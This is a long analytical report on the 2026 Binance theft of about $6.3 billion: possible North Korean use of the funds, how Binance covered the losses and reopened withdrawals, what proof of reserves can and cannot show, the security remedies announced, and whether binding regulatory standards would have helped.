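US officials and many outside experts believe that North Korea spends stolen cryptocurrency on weapons. Greig reports that Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy assistant director in the FBI's Cyber Division, wrote after the Binance theft that the country uses such money for weapons of mass destruction. White cites a 2023 claim by US officials that cybercrime paid for about half of North Korea's ballistic missile programme.

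That figure is hard to check. The officials did not publish a calculation, which would have required knowing both what the missiles cost and how much of the stolen money North Korea managed to spend. Only a year earlier, a White House official had put the share at up to a third. Money is also interchangeable, so if stolen coins pay for fuel and the fuel budget then pays for a missile, the theft could be counted as funding either the fuel or the missile.

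A 2025 report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which White also cites, contains firmer evidence because it concerns particular kinds of purchase. The team found that North Korea had used stablecoins directly in deals for military equipment and for raw materials such as copper, which is used in ammunition. The United States and ten partner countries set up the team after Russia ended the work of the UN's panel of experts in 2024. Its members share an interest in enforcing sanctions, but readers can at least compare a claim about copper deals with trade records or participants' accounts.

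None of this shows where Binance's money will go. Roughly $3.2 billion remained unfrozen in early November. South Korea's central bank estimates North Korea's annual output at about ten times that, so even part of the money would matter a great deal to the North Korean government. If Barnhart is right about the launderers, North Korea will receive less than the coins' market value, and it may already have been paid for coins that are still sitting in somebody else's wallets.

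## Covering the losses and reopening the exchange

On the morning of 30 October, Binance owed its customers the same number of coins as the day before but had $6.3 billion less to pay them with. In a notice that day, it promised to cover all losses "from the SAFU fund and the company's funds". Small print at the end lets the company "amend or cancel this announcement at any time". This wording is probably routine, but it means customers were relying more on the company's money and its wish to stay in business than on a guarantee they could enforce.

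Other exchanges have dealt with thefts differently. After a theft in 2016, Bitfinex cut every customer's balance by 36% and issued tokens for the missing amount, then bought the tokens back within eight months. Mt. Gox went bankrupt in 2014, and its customers waited about ten years to get any bitcoin back. The Straits Times' *Binance resumes bitcoin, ether withdrawals after covering bulk of stolen US$6.3 billion* (2026) cites $162.8 billion in customer assets from Binance's 2025 annual report. If Binance had spread its loss evenly across those assets, each customer would have lost about 3.9% of their balance. That would have ruined few people, but it would have shown all 335 million registered users that a Binance balance can shrink overnight.

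### SAFU and the other sources of money

Binance set up the Secure Asset Fund for Users (SAFU) in July 2018 as a reserve built from a share of its trading fees. The company used it in May 2019, when thieves took about 7,000 bitcoin, then worth $40 million. In February 2026 Binance converted the fund into roughly 15,000 bitcoin, according to *Binance SAFU Fund Is Half Spent After the Hack* (Stone, 2026). At early November prices, those bitcoin were worth about $1.16 billion, above the fund's $1 billion target. The October theft was more than five times as large, so SAFU could not have covered it.

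The public ledger shows that 7,499 bitcoin left the SAFU wallet on 31 October. They were worth about $580 million, or 9% of the amount stolen. In its recovery update that day, Binance (2026) names two other sources of funds, its corporate treasury and part of its Futures Insurance Fund, but gives no amount for either. Together, these had to cover most of the remaining 91%.

The Futures Insurance Fund normally protects people who trade with borrowed money. When a losing trader's collateral runs out, the fund pays the winner. If the fund runs out too, the exchange closes winning positions early, and those traders miss out on further profits. Binance says it took only the excess above the level its rules require, but taking money from the fund while prices were falling still left less to cover losses in the next crash.

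Malinga (2026) writes in *Binance resumes withdrawals after crypto heist* that experts assume insurance made the replacement possible. Binance's list contains no insurance policy, and the fund's name may have misled the experts.

Binance has promised to bring SAFU back to about $1 billion but has set no date. On 3 December, *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* (Brooks, 2026), a machine-written article, put the fund at about $500 million. That may be too high. If the wallet still held about 7,500 bitcoin, they were worth only $408 million at the price of $54,341 shown beside the article. At that price, Binance would need to buy about 10,900 bitcoin to reach the target, far more than it took out. A theft large enough to require the reserve may also push down the price of bitcoin, reducing the value of a reserve held in it.

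SAFU is half empty, which also matters because part of its money counts towards the capital that the financial regulator of Abu Dhabi Global Market requires. The regulator supervises Nest Clearing and Custody, the Binance company that holds the fund.

### What "replenished" means for a customer

Binance said in an early update that it had covered about 80% of the loss. It reported 90% by the afternoon of 31 October and 95%, or about $6 billion, on 1 November. In its report of 3 November, however, Binance stated that 98% of the affected token assets had been replenished "as of 31 October". That is hard to reconcile with the lower figure given for the next day, a difference of about $190 million. Binance may have measured two different things, or the 31 October date may be wrong.

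"Replenished" means that Binance replaced the stolen coins with others. A customer with two ether in her account still saw two ether after the theft, because the thieves had not touched the company's database. But Binance's wallets no longer held enough coins to cover all customer balances, and replenishing them closed that gap. Headlines that say Binance "repaid" its users are slightly misleading, because customers lost access to their coins for a while, not the coins themselves. Binance's promise to absorb the stolen funds does not obviously cover the cost of waiting.

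The overall percentages also don't show which customers were still exposed. By 31 October Binance described ten tokens as fully backed, including bitcoin, ether, USDT and XRP, so the whole shortfall was in smaller tokens. As a hypothetical example, if customers own 100 million units of a minor token, thieves take 20 million and Binance buys back 8 million, that token is 88% backed, even if the total for all tokens is 98%.

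The big tokens were much easier to replace than the smaller ones. More than half of the stolen money was in dollar stablecoins, which a company with enough dollars can get from the issuers at a fixed price. Smaller tokens took longer because few people sell them. A buyer who needs 12 million units of a thinly traded token pushes the price up with every purchase, and sellers who have read the news know that this buyer has to buy. Binance bought some of these tokens on the open market and some through private deals with large holders, which move the price less.

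### How much Binance has lost

Binance puts the assets taken at $6.34 billion and those frozen or intercepted at $2.85 billion. The difference, $3.49 billion, would be the net loss only if all the frozen and intercepted assets were returned at full value and nothing else were recovered.

None of the frozen money had been confirmed as returned by late November, and Binance may have to wait longest for the USDC. On 23 November, US prosecutors filed a forfeiture complaint for more than $1.1 billion in USDC at 36 addresses on 18 blockchains. Circle can block those tokens but cannot move them out of the thieves' wallets, so it proposes to issue the same amount of new USDC to the US government once a court orders forfeiture. Binance agreed to the court order that keeps the tokens frozen, but it would still have to establish its claim to the money, either in court or with the government afterwards.

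| If this happens | Binance's loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing comes back | $6.34 billion |
| All frozen assets come back except the USDC that prosecutors are seeking | About $4.6 billion |
| All frozen assets come back | $3.49 billion |
| All frozen assets come back, and so do the 18,270 stolen bitcoin | About $2.5 billion |

The last row values the bitcoin at the early December price. At the 29 October price, it would have reduced the loss by about another $400 million. The table excludes lawyers' fees, the cost of rebuilding systems and Binance's lost business.

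The starting figure could also change, since EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) notes that it is preliminary and depends on reconciliation, which here means matching every outgoing transfer against the company's records to separate theft from ordinary business. Price changes matter less than they seem to, because Binance owed its customers coins rather than dollars and replaced most of them within three days of the theft. The later fall in the market did not make those purchases cheaper, but it did reduce the value of any bitcoin or ether that Binance may recover.

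### Reopening in stages

Bitcoin withdrawals resumed shortly after 06:00 UTC on Sunday 1 November, at most 58 hours after Binance had suspended them. Ether, BNB and some USDT and USDC withdrawals followed the same day. The first phase covered 15 assets, including XRP and dogecoin. Binance's target for another group, which included Litecoin, was 13 November. On 26 November the company announced that it had restored withdrawals except on some networks that were down for maintenance or upgrades, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (2026). Binance said those networks accounted for a very small share of its normal withdrawal traffic.

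There were good technical reasons for going slowly. The attackers had misused the signing service itself, so switching it back on before finding every way in could have restarted the theft. Each blockchain also needs its own signing software and hot wallet, and staff had to check both and refill the wallet. Reopening one network first would put only one wallet at risk if something went wrong. Customers would also all try to withdraw their funds at once, and Binance warned them to expect delays and failed attempts.

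Reopening quickly also had advantages. Customers who cannot withdraw their funds cannot use them to pay suppliers or move collateral to another exchange. A long wait also makes a rush of withdrawals more likely. Sandle (2026) argues in *Crypto exchange hacks expose a second danger* that such a rush can be a harder test for an exchange than the theft.

Bybit kept withdrawals open after losing $1.5 billion in February 2025, and received more than 350,000 withdrawal requests in about ten hours. It could do this because the thieves had emptied one cold wallet and Bybit's hot wallets still worked normally. Binance could not do the same on the night of 29 October. Its pause in bitcoin withdrawals was shorter than in 2019, when it stopped withdrawals for about a week over a theft less than a hundredth as large.

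An exchange can also reopen withdrawals in stages to ration money it doesn't have. The order in which Binance reopened them is some evidence that it wasn't doing this. Malinga quotes the company as "prioritising tokens based on the past week's data of user demand", and it did first reopen the tokens that customers most wanted to withdraw. An exchange short of bitcoin would be unlikely to start with bitcoin. The evidence is weaker for the smaller tokens, which reopened last and which Binance was still buying, so some of the delay attributed to checks may have been due to a shortage.

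### How much customers withdrew

In the nine and a half hours after withdrawals reopened, customers withdrew $3.64 billion more than they deposited, or roughly 2% of what Binance held, according to a CNBC report cited in *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance* (Stone, 2026). Stone cites CoinDesk's figure of $4.72 billion for the total by 3 November. *Binance Customers Are Pulling Billions After a Record Crypto Hack* (International Business Times, 2026) already reported about $4.7 billion on the morning of 2 November, New York time. The two figures agree, but both may come from the same count.

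If the dates are right, most of the rush to withdraw was over within a day. Customers withdrew an average of about $383 million an hour in the first nine and a half hours. Over the next 24 hours they withdrew about $1.06 billion more, or $44 million an hour. After that the total barely changed.

These numbers probably understate how many people wanted to leave. Customers whose tokens could not yet be withdrawn had to sell them on Binance for a coin such as bitcoin and withdraw that instead. Outside trackers also estimate net flows from what enters and leaves the exchange's known addresses. Binance was buying replacement coins in the same days, and any that arrived at those addresses would have hidden part of the outflow.

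A net outflow of about 3% of customer assets is modest after the largest theft in the industry's history. FTX received about $6 billion in withdrawal requests over three days in November 2022 and then stopped paying, because it had lent its customers' money to a trading firm with the same owner. Binance paid out most of that amount in less time, days after losing $6.3 billion.

### What a proof of reserves shows

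To reassure customers, Binance pointed them to its proof of reserves, a published comparison between the coins an exchange holds and the coins it owes. The comparison works roughly like this:

1. The exchange picks a moment and records every customer's balance in each token.
2. It computes a fingerprint of each customer's record, combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint is left. It publishes that one. Changing any single balance would change it.
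3. It publishes the total it owes in each token and the total it holds at its own addresses. If customers own 10 bitcoin and the exchange holds 10.4, the ratio is 104%.
4. It produces a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that shows a statement to be true without revealing the data behind it. Here the statement is that the published total really is the sum of the recorded balances and that no account has a negative net balance.
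5. Each customer can check that the records behind the published fingerprint include her own balance.

The ban on negative balances stops an easy fraud. Without it, an exchange that owes 10 bitcoin but holds only 6 could invent a customer with a balance of minus 4, and its books would match. The exchange could also make them match by leaving out real customers, which only step 5 guards against. Suppose it drops 1,000 accounts and one customer in 200 checks. The chance that none of the 1,000 notices is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, if the accounts are chosen at random. The real chance would be higher, because the exchange would choose accounts that nobody had opened for years.

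This kind of proof of reserves would have exposed FTX, which held almost none of the bitcoin it owed. It is much less useful for judging whether a company can bear a large loss. The PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors, warned in March 2023 that such reports are not audits and do not show whether an exchange has borrowed the assets it presents.

A proof of reserves would not show whether an exchange had suffered no theft, replaced stolen coins with its own money, or borrowed coins to replace them. In a hypothetical example, an exchange owes customers $100 billion, holds exactly that in coins, and has another $8 billion of its own. If thieves take $6.34 billion and the exchange replaces it from its own money, its reserve ratio is 100% both before the theft and after the replacement. But its own funds fall to $1.66 billion, and a second theft of the same size would make it insolvent.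 If it borrows the $6.34 billion in coins instead, the ratio is again 100%.

The snapshot also shows an exchange's holdings at only one moment. An hour later, the exchange could return borrowed coins or lose its own to another thief. Control of an address does not establish who has a legal claim to the coins in it, since a lender may have taken them as security.

### Binance's proof after the theft, and the doubts about its solvency

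Binance took its first snapshot after the theft at 00:00 UTC on 31 October, about 24 hours after the last stolen coins had left. It published the totals that day, but the zero-knowledge proof takes 40 to 50 hours to compute, and Binance expected to have it by 3 November. Withdrawals reopened on Sunday, 1 November, so customers deciding that day whether to leave had the company's totals but no proof that they were correct.

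The proof also covered few of the tokens on offer. 채 (2026), in *바이낸스, 영지식 준비금 증명 범위 넓힌다…지금 이용자가 대조 가능한 토큰은 10개가 전부*, reports that users could check only ten tokens and that Binance planned a wider snapshot for 4 November. The ten tokens were the ones Binance had already described as fully backed. The proof left out the tokens Binance was still short of, which customers had most reason to check.

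By 13 November a new snapshot was out. Basis Desk's *Binance Covers $6.3B Exploit, Awaits ZK Reserves Proof* (2026) gives the reserve ratio for USDT as 104.3%, with a surplus of 1.06 billion. That implies customers owned about 24.7 billion USDT and Binance held about 25.7 billion. The proofs for individual users were again not yet available.

Lionel Laurent, in The Straits Times' *Binance says everything is OK. It really isn’t* (2026), contrasts the company's soothing messages with the size of the theft and finds the explanation of an engineer's compromised laptop far from reassuring. Law360's *Binance's $6.3B Crypto Hack Puts Customer Trust To The Test* lists the company's ability to repay the losses among the factors likely to decide whether investors stay.

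Binance clearly had enough coins at hand in November to pay the customers who asked for them, because it paid out $4.7 billion net in about two days and went on to reopen the rest of the exchange. Outsiders have little evidence of how much money the company has left after covering the loss. Binance has not published how much came from its treasury. Either the treasury was large enough to produce more than $5 billion in three days or Binance had help, as Bybit did when it openly borrowed ether from other companies after its theft. Binance says that it used its own money, and nothing public contradicts this, but a proof of reserves could not confirm it.

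Binance had not refilled SAFU by early December, which is a weak reason to doubt that it had billions to spare. A company with that much money could have refilled the fund in November, while bitcoin was getting cheaper, and earned some goodwill. But Binance may have been keeping cash for other needs or waiting for a lower price. An audited balance sheet drawn up after the theft, including the company's debts, would be far better evidence than another snapshot.

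### Prices and trading

Crypto prices fell by about 3% to 4% on 30 October, judging by TRM's two valuations of the stolen coins, which is not unusual for this market. Changpeng Zhao gave US law enforcement much of the credit for bitcoin not falling further. He may be partly right, because traders had less reason to fear a mass sale of the stolen coins once the authorities were tracking them. The promise to cover all losses probably mattered more, since customers who expect to be paid in full have no need to panic-sell.

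Bitcoin then fell further, from about $77,000 in early November to $69,397 on 13 November and about $54,000 in early December. It would be wrong to attribute most of this 30% drop to the theft. In a 3 November headline that Stone cites, CoinDesk blamed money leaving bitcoin funds and the US midterm elections. The steepest part of the fall came after Binance had reopened, when news about the theft was mostly improving.

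Binance's share of all crypto trading over several months would be a better measure of whether it lost business for good than withdrawals or prices. Net withdrawal figures don't distinguish customers who move their coins to their own wallets for safety, and may bring them back to trade, from those who open accounts at a competitor and may never return.

### Lawsuits

The court cases reported by early December were about who gets the stolen coins. Binance is the claimant in Abu Dhabi, and the USDC itself is the defendant in Washington. Neither case is a claim against Binance for letting the theft happen.

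Nearly 1,700 British users are suing Binance and Zhao for $200 million, alleging that the exchange offered them risky products without regulatory approval, according to South China Morning Post's *UK investors sue Binance and founder Zhao Changpeng for US$200 million* (2026). This is the best-known customer lawsuit of the year, but it became public four months before the theft and is unrelated to it.

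Covering the loss removed the most obvious ground for suing Binance. A customer whose balance is intact can complain only about the delay. A customer who wanted to sell one bitcoin elsewhere on 30 October and had to wait until 1 November might have lost two or three thousand dollars. Binance could reply that its notice had suspended deposits and withdrawals but not trading, so she could have sold the bitcoin on Binance.

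People who were trading with borrowed money may have a better case. When prices fall, they must add collateral or the exchange closes their positions at a loss, and anyone who could not deposit on 30 October could not add collateral from outside the exchange. It therefore matters whether deposits were closed. Binance said in its notice of 30 October that it had suspended them, but Malinga, reporting on the update of 1 November, writes that they stayed open throughout. The notice deserves more weight because Binance issued it at the time, but deposits may have been closed only briefly or only on some networks. Binance's records would show when it stopped crediting deposits and which positions it closed during the suspension.

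## Repairing the defences: what Binance, other exchanges and regulators changed

Binance announced repairs to its security while it was refilling its wallets and reopening withdrawals. It has described them in broad terms, so outsiders can confirm only a few.

### What Binance says it has done

According to Binance's report of 3 November and press summaries of it, the company has:

- closed the entry points it identified;
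- rebuilt or replaced the systems the attackers passed through, including, by Muncaster's account, the internal AI tool and its access controls;
- cancelled the credentials and tokens of the engineers involved, as Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*, reports;
- tightened controls on staff computers;
- added risk controls to the wallet service;
- expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour.

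Any company has to close entry points, rebuild systems and cancel credentials after a break-in. Binance did a smaller version of this clean-up in June, and by its own account the attackers were back on Engineer A's machine in October. *The Human Firewall*, Binance's profile of its security teams, was online by December 2025 and already listed access reviews, device isolation and credential resets among their methods.

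The tighter controls on computers and the wallet service could be real improvements, depending on what they are. "Tighter device controls" might mean that Binance now blocks advertisements in its engineers' browsers, or that nobody can run outside code on a computer that reaches company systems, which would have kept the September malware away from the AI tool.

### What it has promised

Binance is putting more money into AI-based detection and is setting up a security research fund, Reuters reports. It is also reviewing its signing rules, hot wallet controls and incident response. In its notice of 30 October, Binance promised a detailed technical post-mortem once the investigation was complete. The company calls the report of 3 November initial, so that report doesn't fulfil the promise.

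More AI detection is a reasonable investment, but Binance already had a lot of it. The OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), a machine-written database entry, reports that Binance had more than 100 AI models, which blocked 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts between early 2025 and early 2026. Those models protected customers from fraud, and their success is weak evidence that AI can detect the hijacking of a wallet engineer's computer. That task is harder because a model can learn from millions of scams but very few such hijackings.

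False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a company's engineers start 50,000 work sessions a month and an intruder controls one of them. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate sessions raises about 50 false alarms a month, which a small team can investigate. At 1% it raises about 500, and analysts will start closing them unread. An accurate alarm about the AI tool would have given Binance's analysts days to respond, but one about the delegation would have given them only minutes.

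The research fund may help the industry, depending on its size and what it pays for, but it would not directly repair anything at Binance.

### The independent review

On 23 November Binance (2026) announced that it had hired three security companies to review its defences. Mandiant, part of Google Cloud, has investigated attacks by governments for more than 20 years. SlowMist specialises in blockchain security, as does the Vietnamese company Verichains. Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnamese cybersecurity firm selected to review Binance security after $6.3bn heist* (2026) reports that the three will assess Binance's existing infrastructure for weaknesses and that Binance has pledged to act on their findings. No results were public by 26 November. Basis Desk's *Binance Hires Mandiant and SlowMist for Security Audits* (2026), a machine-written summary of the announcement, notes that Binance gave no date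 for finishing the review or publishing it.

iProUP's *Binance contrata a Mandiant, SlowMist y Verichains para otra revisión de seguridad* (2026) describes the review's aim as validating the current infrastructure and assessing the company's security from then on. On 3 November, however, Binance had said that independent reviewers would check its findings about the theft, which is a different task. The reviewers could approve the new signing service without establishing whether someone copied a key from the old one, or what the AI tool did on 20 October. To check Binance's account, they would need copies of the old systems as they were on the night of the theft, and Binance has since rebuilt or replaced those systems.

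Within five days of its theft in February 2025, Bybit had published interim findings from two outside companies, one of them Verichains. Binance's case is harder because it involves three computers, several months of activity and deleted logs, but Binance took 25 days just to name its reviewers.

Two of the three reviewers have worked with Binance or its blockchain before. In a company profile from July, SlowMist (2026) lists Binance among the businesses it has worked with. Verichains says that BNB Chain, the blockchain Binance launched, is a client and that it helped investigate the 2022 BNB theft. Reviewers who know the company can work faster, and a second theft after a favourable report would embarrass them badly. But they have a commercial reason to be lenient with a large customer.

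Deloitte Tohmatsu's study for Japan's financial regulator lists what to check in an outside assessment: what it covered, when it took place, what it left out, how qualified the assessors were, and whether the company fixed the problems. At Binance, what an assessment left out probably matters most. If it covered the signing service but not engineers' laptops and the AI tool, it would miss the route the attackers took to the signing service.

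### Each failure and its remedy

| Failure | Announced remedy | What an outsider can check | What remains unaddressed in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered download in June | Tighter device controls | Nothing | Which programs engineers may install |
| Wallet team left exposed after the June clean-up | None specific | Nothing | How Binance protects a team once attackers know its members |
| Fake interview and coding test | Device controls, AI detection | Nothing | Whether outside code can still run on work computers |
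| AI tool used to reach two more computers | Tool and access controls rebuilt | Nothing | What the tool can reach, and with whose permissions |
| Deployment token on a laptop | Old credentials cancelled | Nothing | How long new tokens last and what they allow |
| Signing service accepted the attackers' requests | New risk controls, review of signing rules | Whether Binance's wallets sign further delegations | Whether an independent program checks each payment, and any hourly limit |
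| Billions of dollars in one hot wallet | Review of hot wallet controls | Balances of known wallets | A published ceiling |
| Slow removal of the delegation | Procedure developed that night, review of incident response | That Binance removed the delegation | How quickly staff could do it again |

The hot wallet balances offer the best check. Anyone can add up the coins at Binance's known hot addresses each week and compare the total with what the company says it owes customers. A lower ratio that lasted for months would suggest that Binance now keeps less money within a thief's reach. The comparison should count coins, not their dollar value, because prices fell sharply in November and would make the balances look smaller anyway. It would miss any new hot wallet that has not been publicly identified.

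The check on delegations is weaker. If no Binance wallet signs another one, the signers may be refusing them, or nobody may have asked.

Binance could fill most of the other information gaps with a few sentences. For example, it could publish the maximum lifetime of a deployment token without helping an attacker much.

### Changes outside Binance

There is little public evidence that the theft has changed practice at other companies. Rival exchanges and custody firms, which store cryptocurrency for other businesses, have good reason to keep new defences secret, so they may have made changes without announcing them. They had enough information to act on, since the attackers' delegations were public from the first night.

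Some developers of consumer wallets had restricted delegations before the theft. MetaMask, a widely used Ethereum wallet, lets its users delegate only to a contract that its developers provide. A thief can't bypass this restriction by tricking a user into clicking on something, but it offers no protection if the thief has the key. Exchanges mostly run their own signing software, so they have to build such a restriction themselves.

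Ethereum's developers could hardly have changed EIP-7702 itself by early December. Adding an expiry date to delegations would require a network upgrade, which usually takes many months because developers have to agree on it and test it before the people running the network install it.

Insurers have little power to make exchanges improve their security, because the sums they cover are small compared with what a wallet like Binance 14 holds. Coinbase, the largest US exchange, disclosed in 2019 that its policy for hot wallets covered up to $255 million, about a tenth of what the attackers took from Binance 14 in one transaction. Insurers could refuse to cover exchanges with weak security, but an exchange that expects to bear nearly all of a loss itself has little reason to accept an insurer's conditions.

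No regulator appears to have adopted a binding rule in response to the theft in the five weeks after it. Two weeks before the theft, on 15 October, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, published advice that closely fits the case. It recommended giving AI agents limited privileges and separate identities, restricting the network addresses they can contact and logging their important actions, according to Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026). The attackers used Binance's tool five days after the advice appeared, so it could have helped only if Binance already followed these practices.

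After the theft, Verichains' founder, Nguyen Le Thanh, argued in the Tuoi Tre News article that finding and patching flaws is becoming obsolete, because AI discovers them faster than people can fix them. Thanh recommended several layers of defence, so that no single failure would compromise a whole system. That is good advice for Binance, even though nothing in the company's account involves an unpatched flaw.

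Most of the relevant rules and proposals are therefore older than the theft.

| Measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Japan: exchanges keep at least 95% of customers' coins offline and match the rest with their own | 2020 | Binding |
| Hong Kong: licensed platforms keep 98% of customers' coins offline | 2023 | Binding |
| European Union: security testing and incident reporting for financial firms, including licensed crypto companies | January 2025 | Binding |
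| Japan's policy for strengthening exchange cybersecurity | April 2026 | Official policy |
| Deloitte Tohmatsu's recommendations to improve Japan's guidelines | June 2026 | Proposal |
| CERT-In's guidance on AI agents | October 2026 | Advice |
| Verichains' call for layered defences | November 2026 | A company's statement |

### What Japan had already asked for

Japan's Financial Services Agency published its cybersecurity policy for exchanges in April 2026, six months before the theft. Deloitte Tohmatsu's study followed in June, partly to help the agency revise its supervisory guidelines for exchanges. The study is not the agency's official view, but it shows how much specialists already understood about the problem.

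The researchers examined ten attacks, including those on Bybit and Kelp DAO, and compared the methods with existing Japanese and international guidelines. They then picked five areas for improvement:

1. risks from outside suppliers;
2. malicious code and tampering with programs;
3. unauthorised transfers;
4. smart contracts and decentralised finance;
5. better use of external assessments.

They also urged exchanges to isolate critical systems and control development environments. Both recommendations apply directly to a company where someone could reach the signing service from a developer's laptop.

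The study found that supplier breaches were rare but very costly. Still, the emphasis on suppliers fits the Bybit theft, the previous record, better than this one.

The comparison with existing guidelines showed that they already contained items on the main weaknesses, which weakens the case for more rules. The researchers concluded that exchanges need to turn these general items into specific controls that suit their own wallets, suppliers and ways of managing keys. For instance, a company can meet a requirement for "appropriate access control" on paper even if a deployment token is stored on an engineer's laptop.

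### Would binding standards have helped?

The best argument for binding standards is that an exchange doesn't suffer all the harm from a theft. Binance has promised to cover the stolen coins, but its customers lost access to their money for days or weeks. If the FBI is right about the thieves, other countries may face weapons that the money helps to pay for. An exchange deciding whether a safer signing system is worth the delay to its customers has little reason to consider the harm to others. Competitors that skip the safer system can offer faster withdrawals, so careful companies lose business unless the standards apply to everyone.

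Opponents can point out that Binance had already passed a demanding audit. It completed a SOC 2 Type II examination some years ago, according to Cryptonewz's undated article *Binance Successfully Completes SOC 2 Type II Compliance Audit*. In such an examination, an outside auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months, but the company largely decides which systems and controls to include. Thieves also robbed DMM Bitcoin despite Japan's strict rules. Binance's MPC wallet would probably have met a rule on key storage, and a checklist from 2024 would have been unlikely to mention EIP-7702 delegations or internal AI tools. Documenting compliance with an old list also leaves staff less time to look for new problems.

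These objections are strong against rules that prescribe particular products or procedures, but much weaker against a limit on how much an exchange can lose, because such a limit works no matter how the thieves get in.

Even then, the level of the limit matters. Japan's rule would have let Binance keep 5% of its $162.8 billion in customer assets in hot wallets. That is $8.14 billion, more than was stolen. Hong Kong's 2% limit would have allowed $3.26 billion. If all the stolen coins belonged to customers, that limit would have cut the loss by at least $3.08 billion, or 49%.

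The stricter limit would have left Binance with only $3.26 billion in its hot wallets, less than the $3.64 billion net that customers withdrew in the first hours after reopening. Binance would have had to move more money out of cold storage during the rush, with people approving large transfers under pressure.

The other half of Japan's rule would have helped customers without slowing withdrawals. It requires an exchange to hold its own coins offline, matching the type and amount of customers' coins in its hot wallets. If Binance had done this, it could have replaced the smaller tokens immediately instead of looking for sellers. But an exchange with $6.34 billion of customers' coins in hot wallets would have to own another $6.34 billion in coins that it couldn't use for anything else.

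A regulator can also require live tests. The European Union's rules already make the most important financial firms hire testers to attack their working systems at least once every three years. Such a test would have helped at Binance only if it had reached the signing service, and testers who start from outside may not get in before their contract ends. A supervisor could instead have them start from an ordinary engineer's laptop, on the assumption that someone will eventually download a malicious file.
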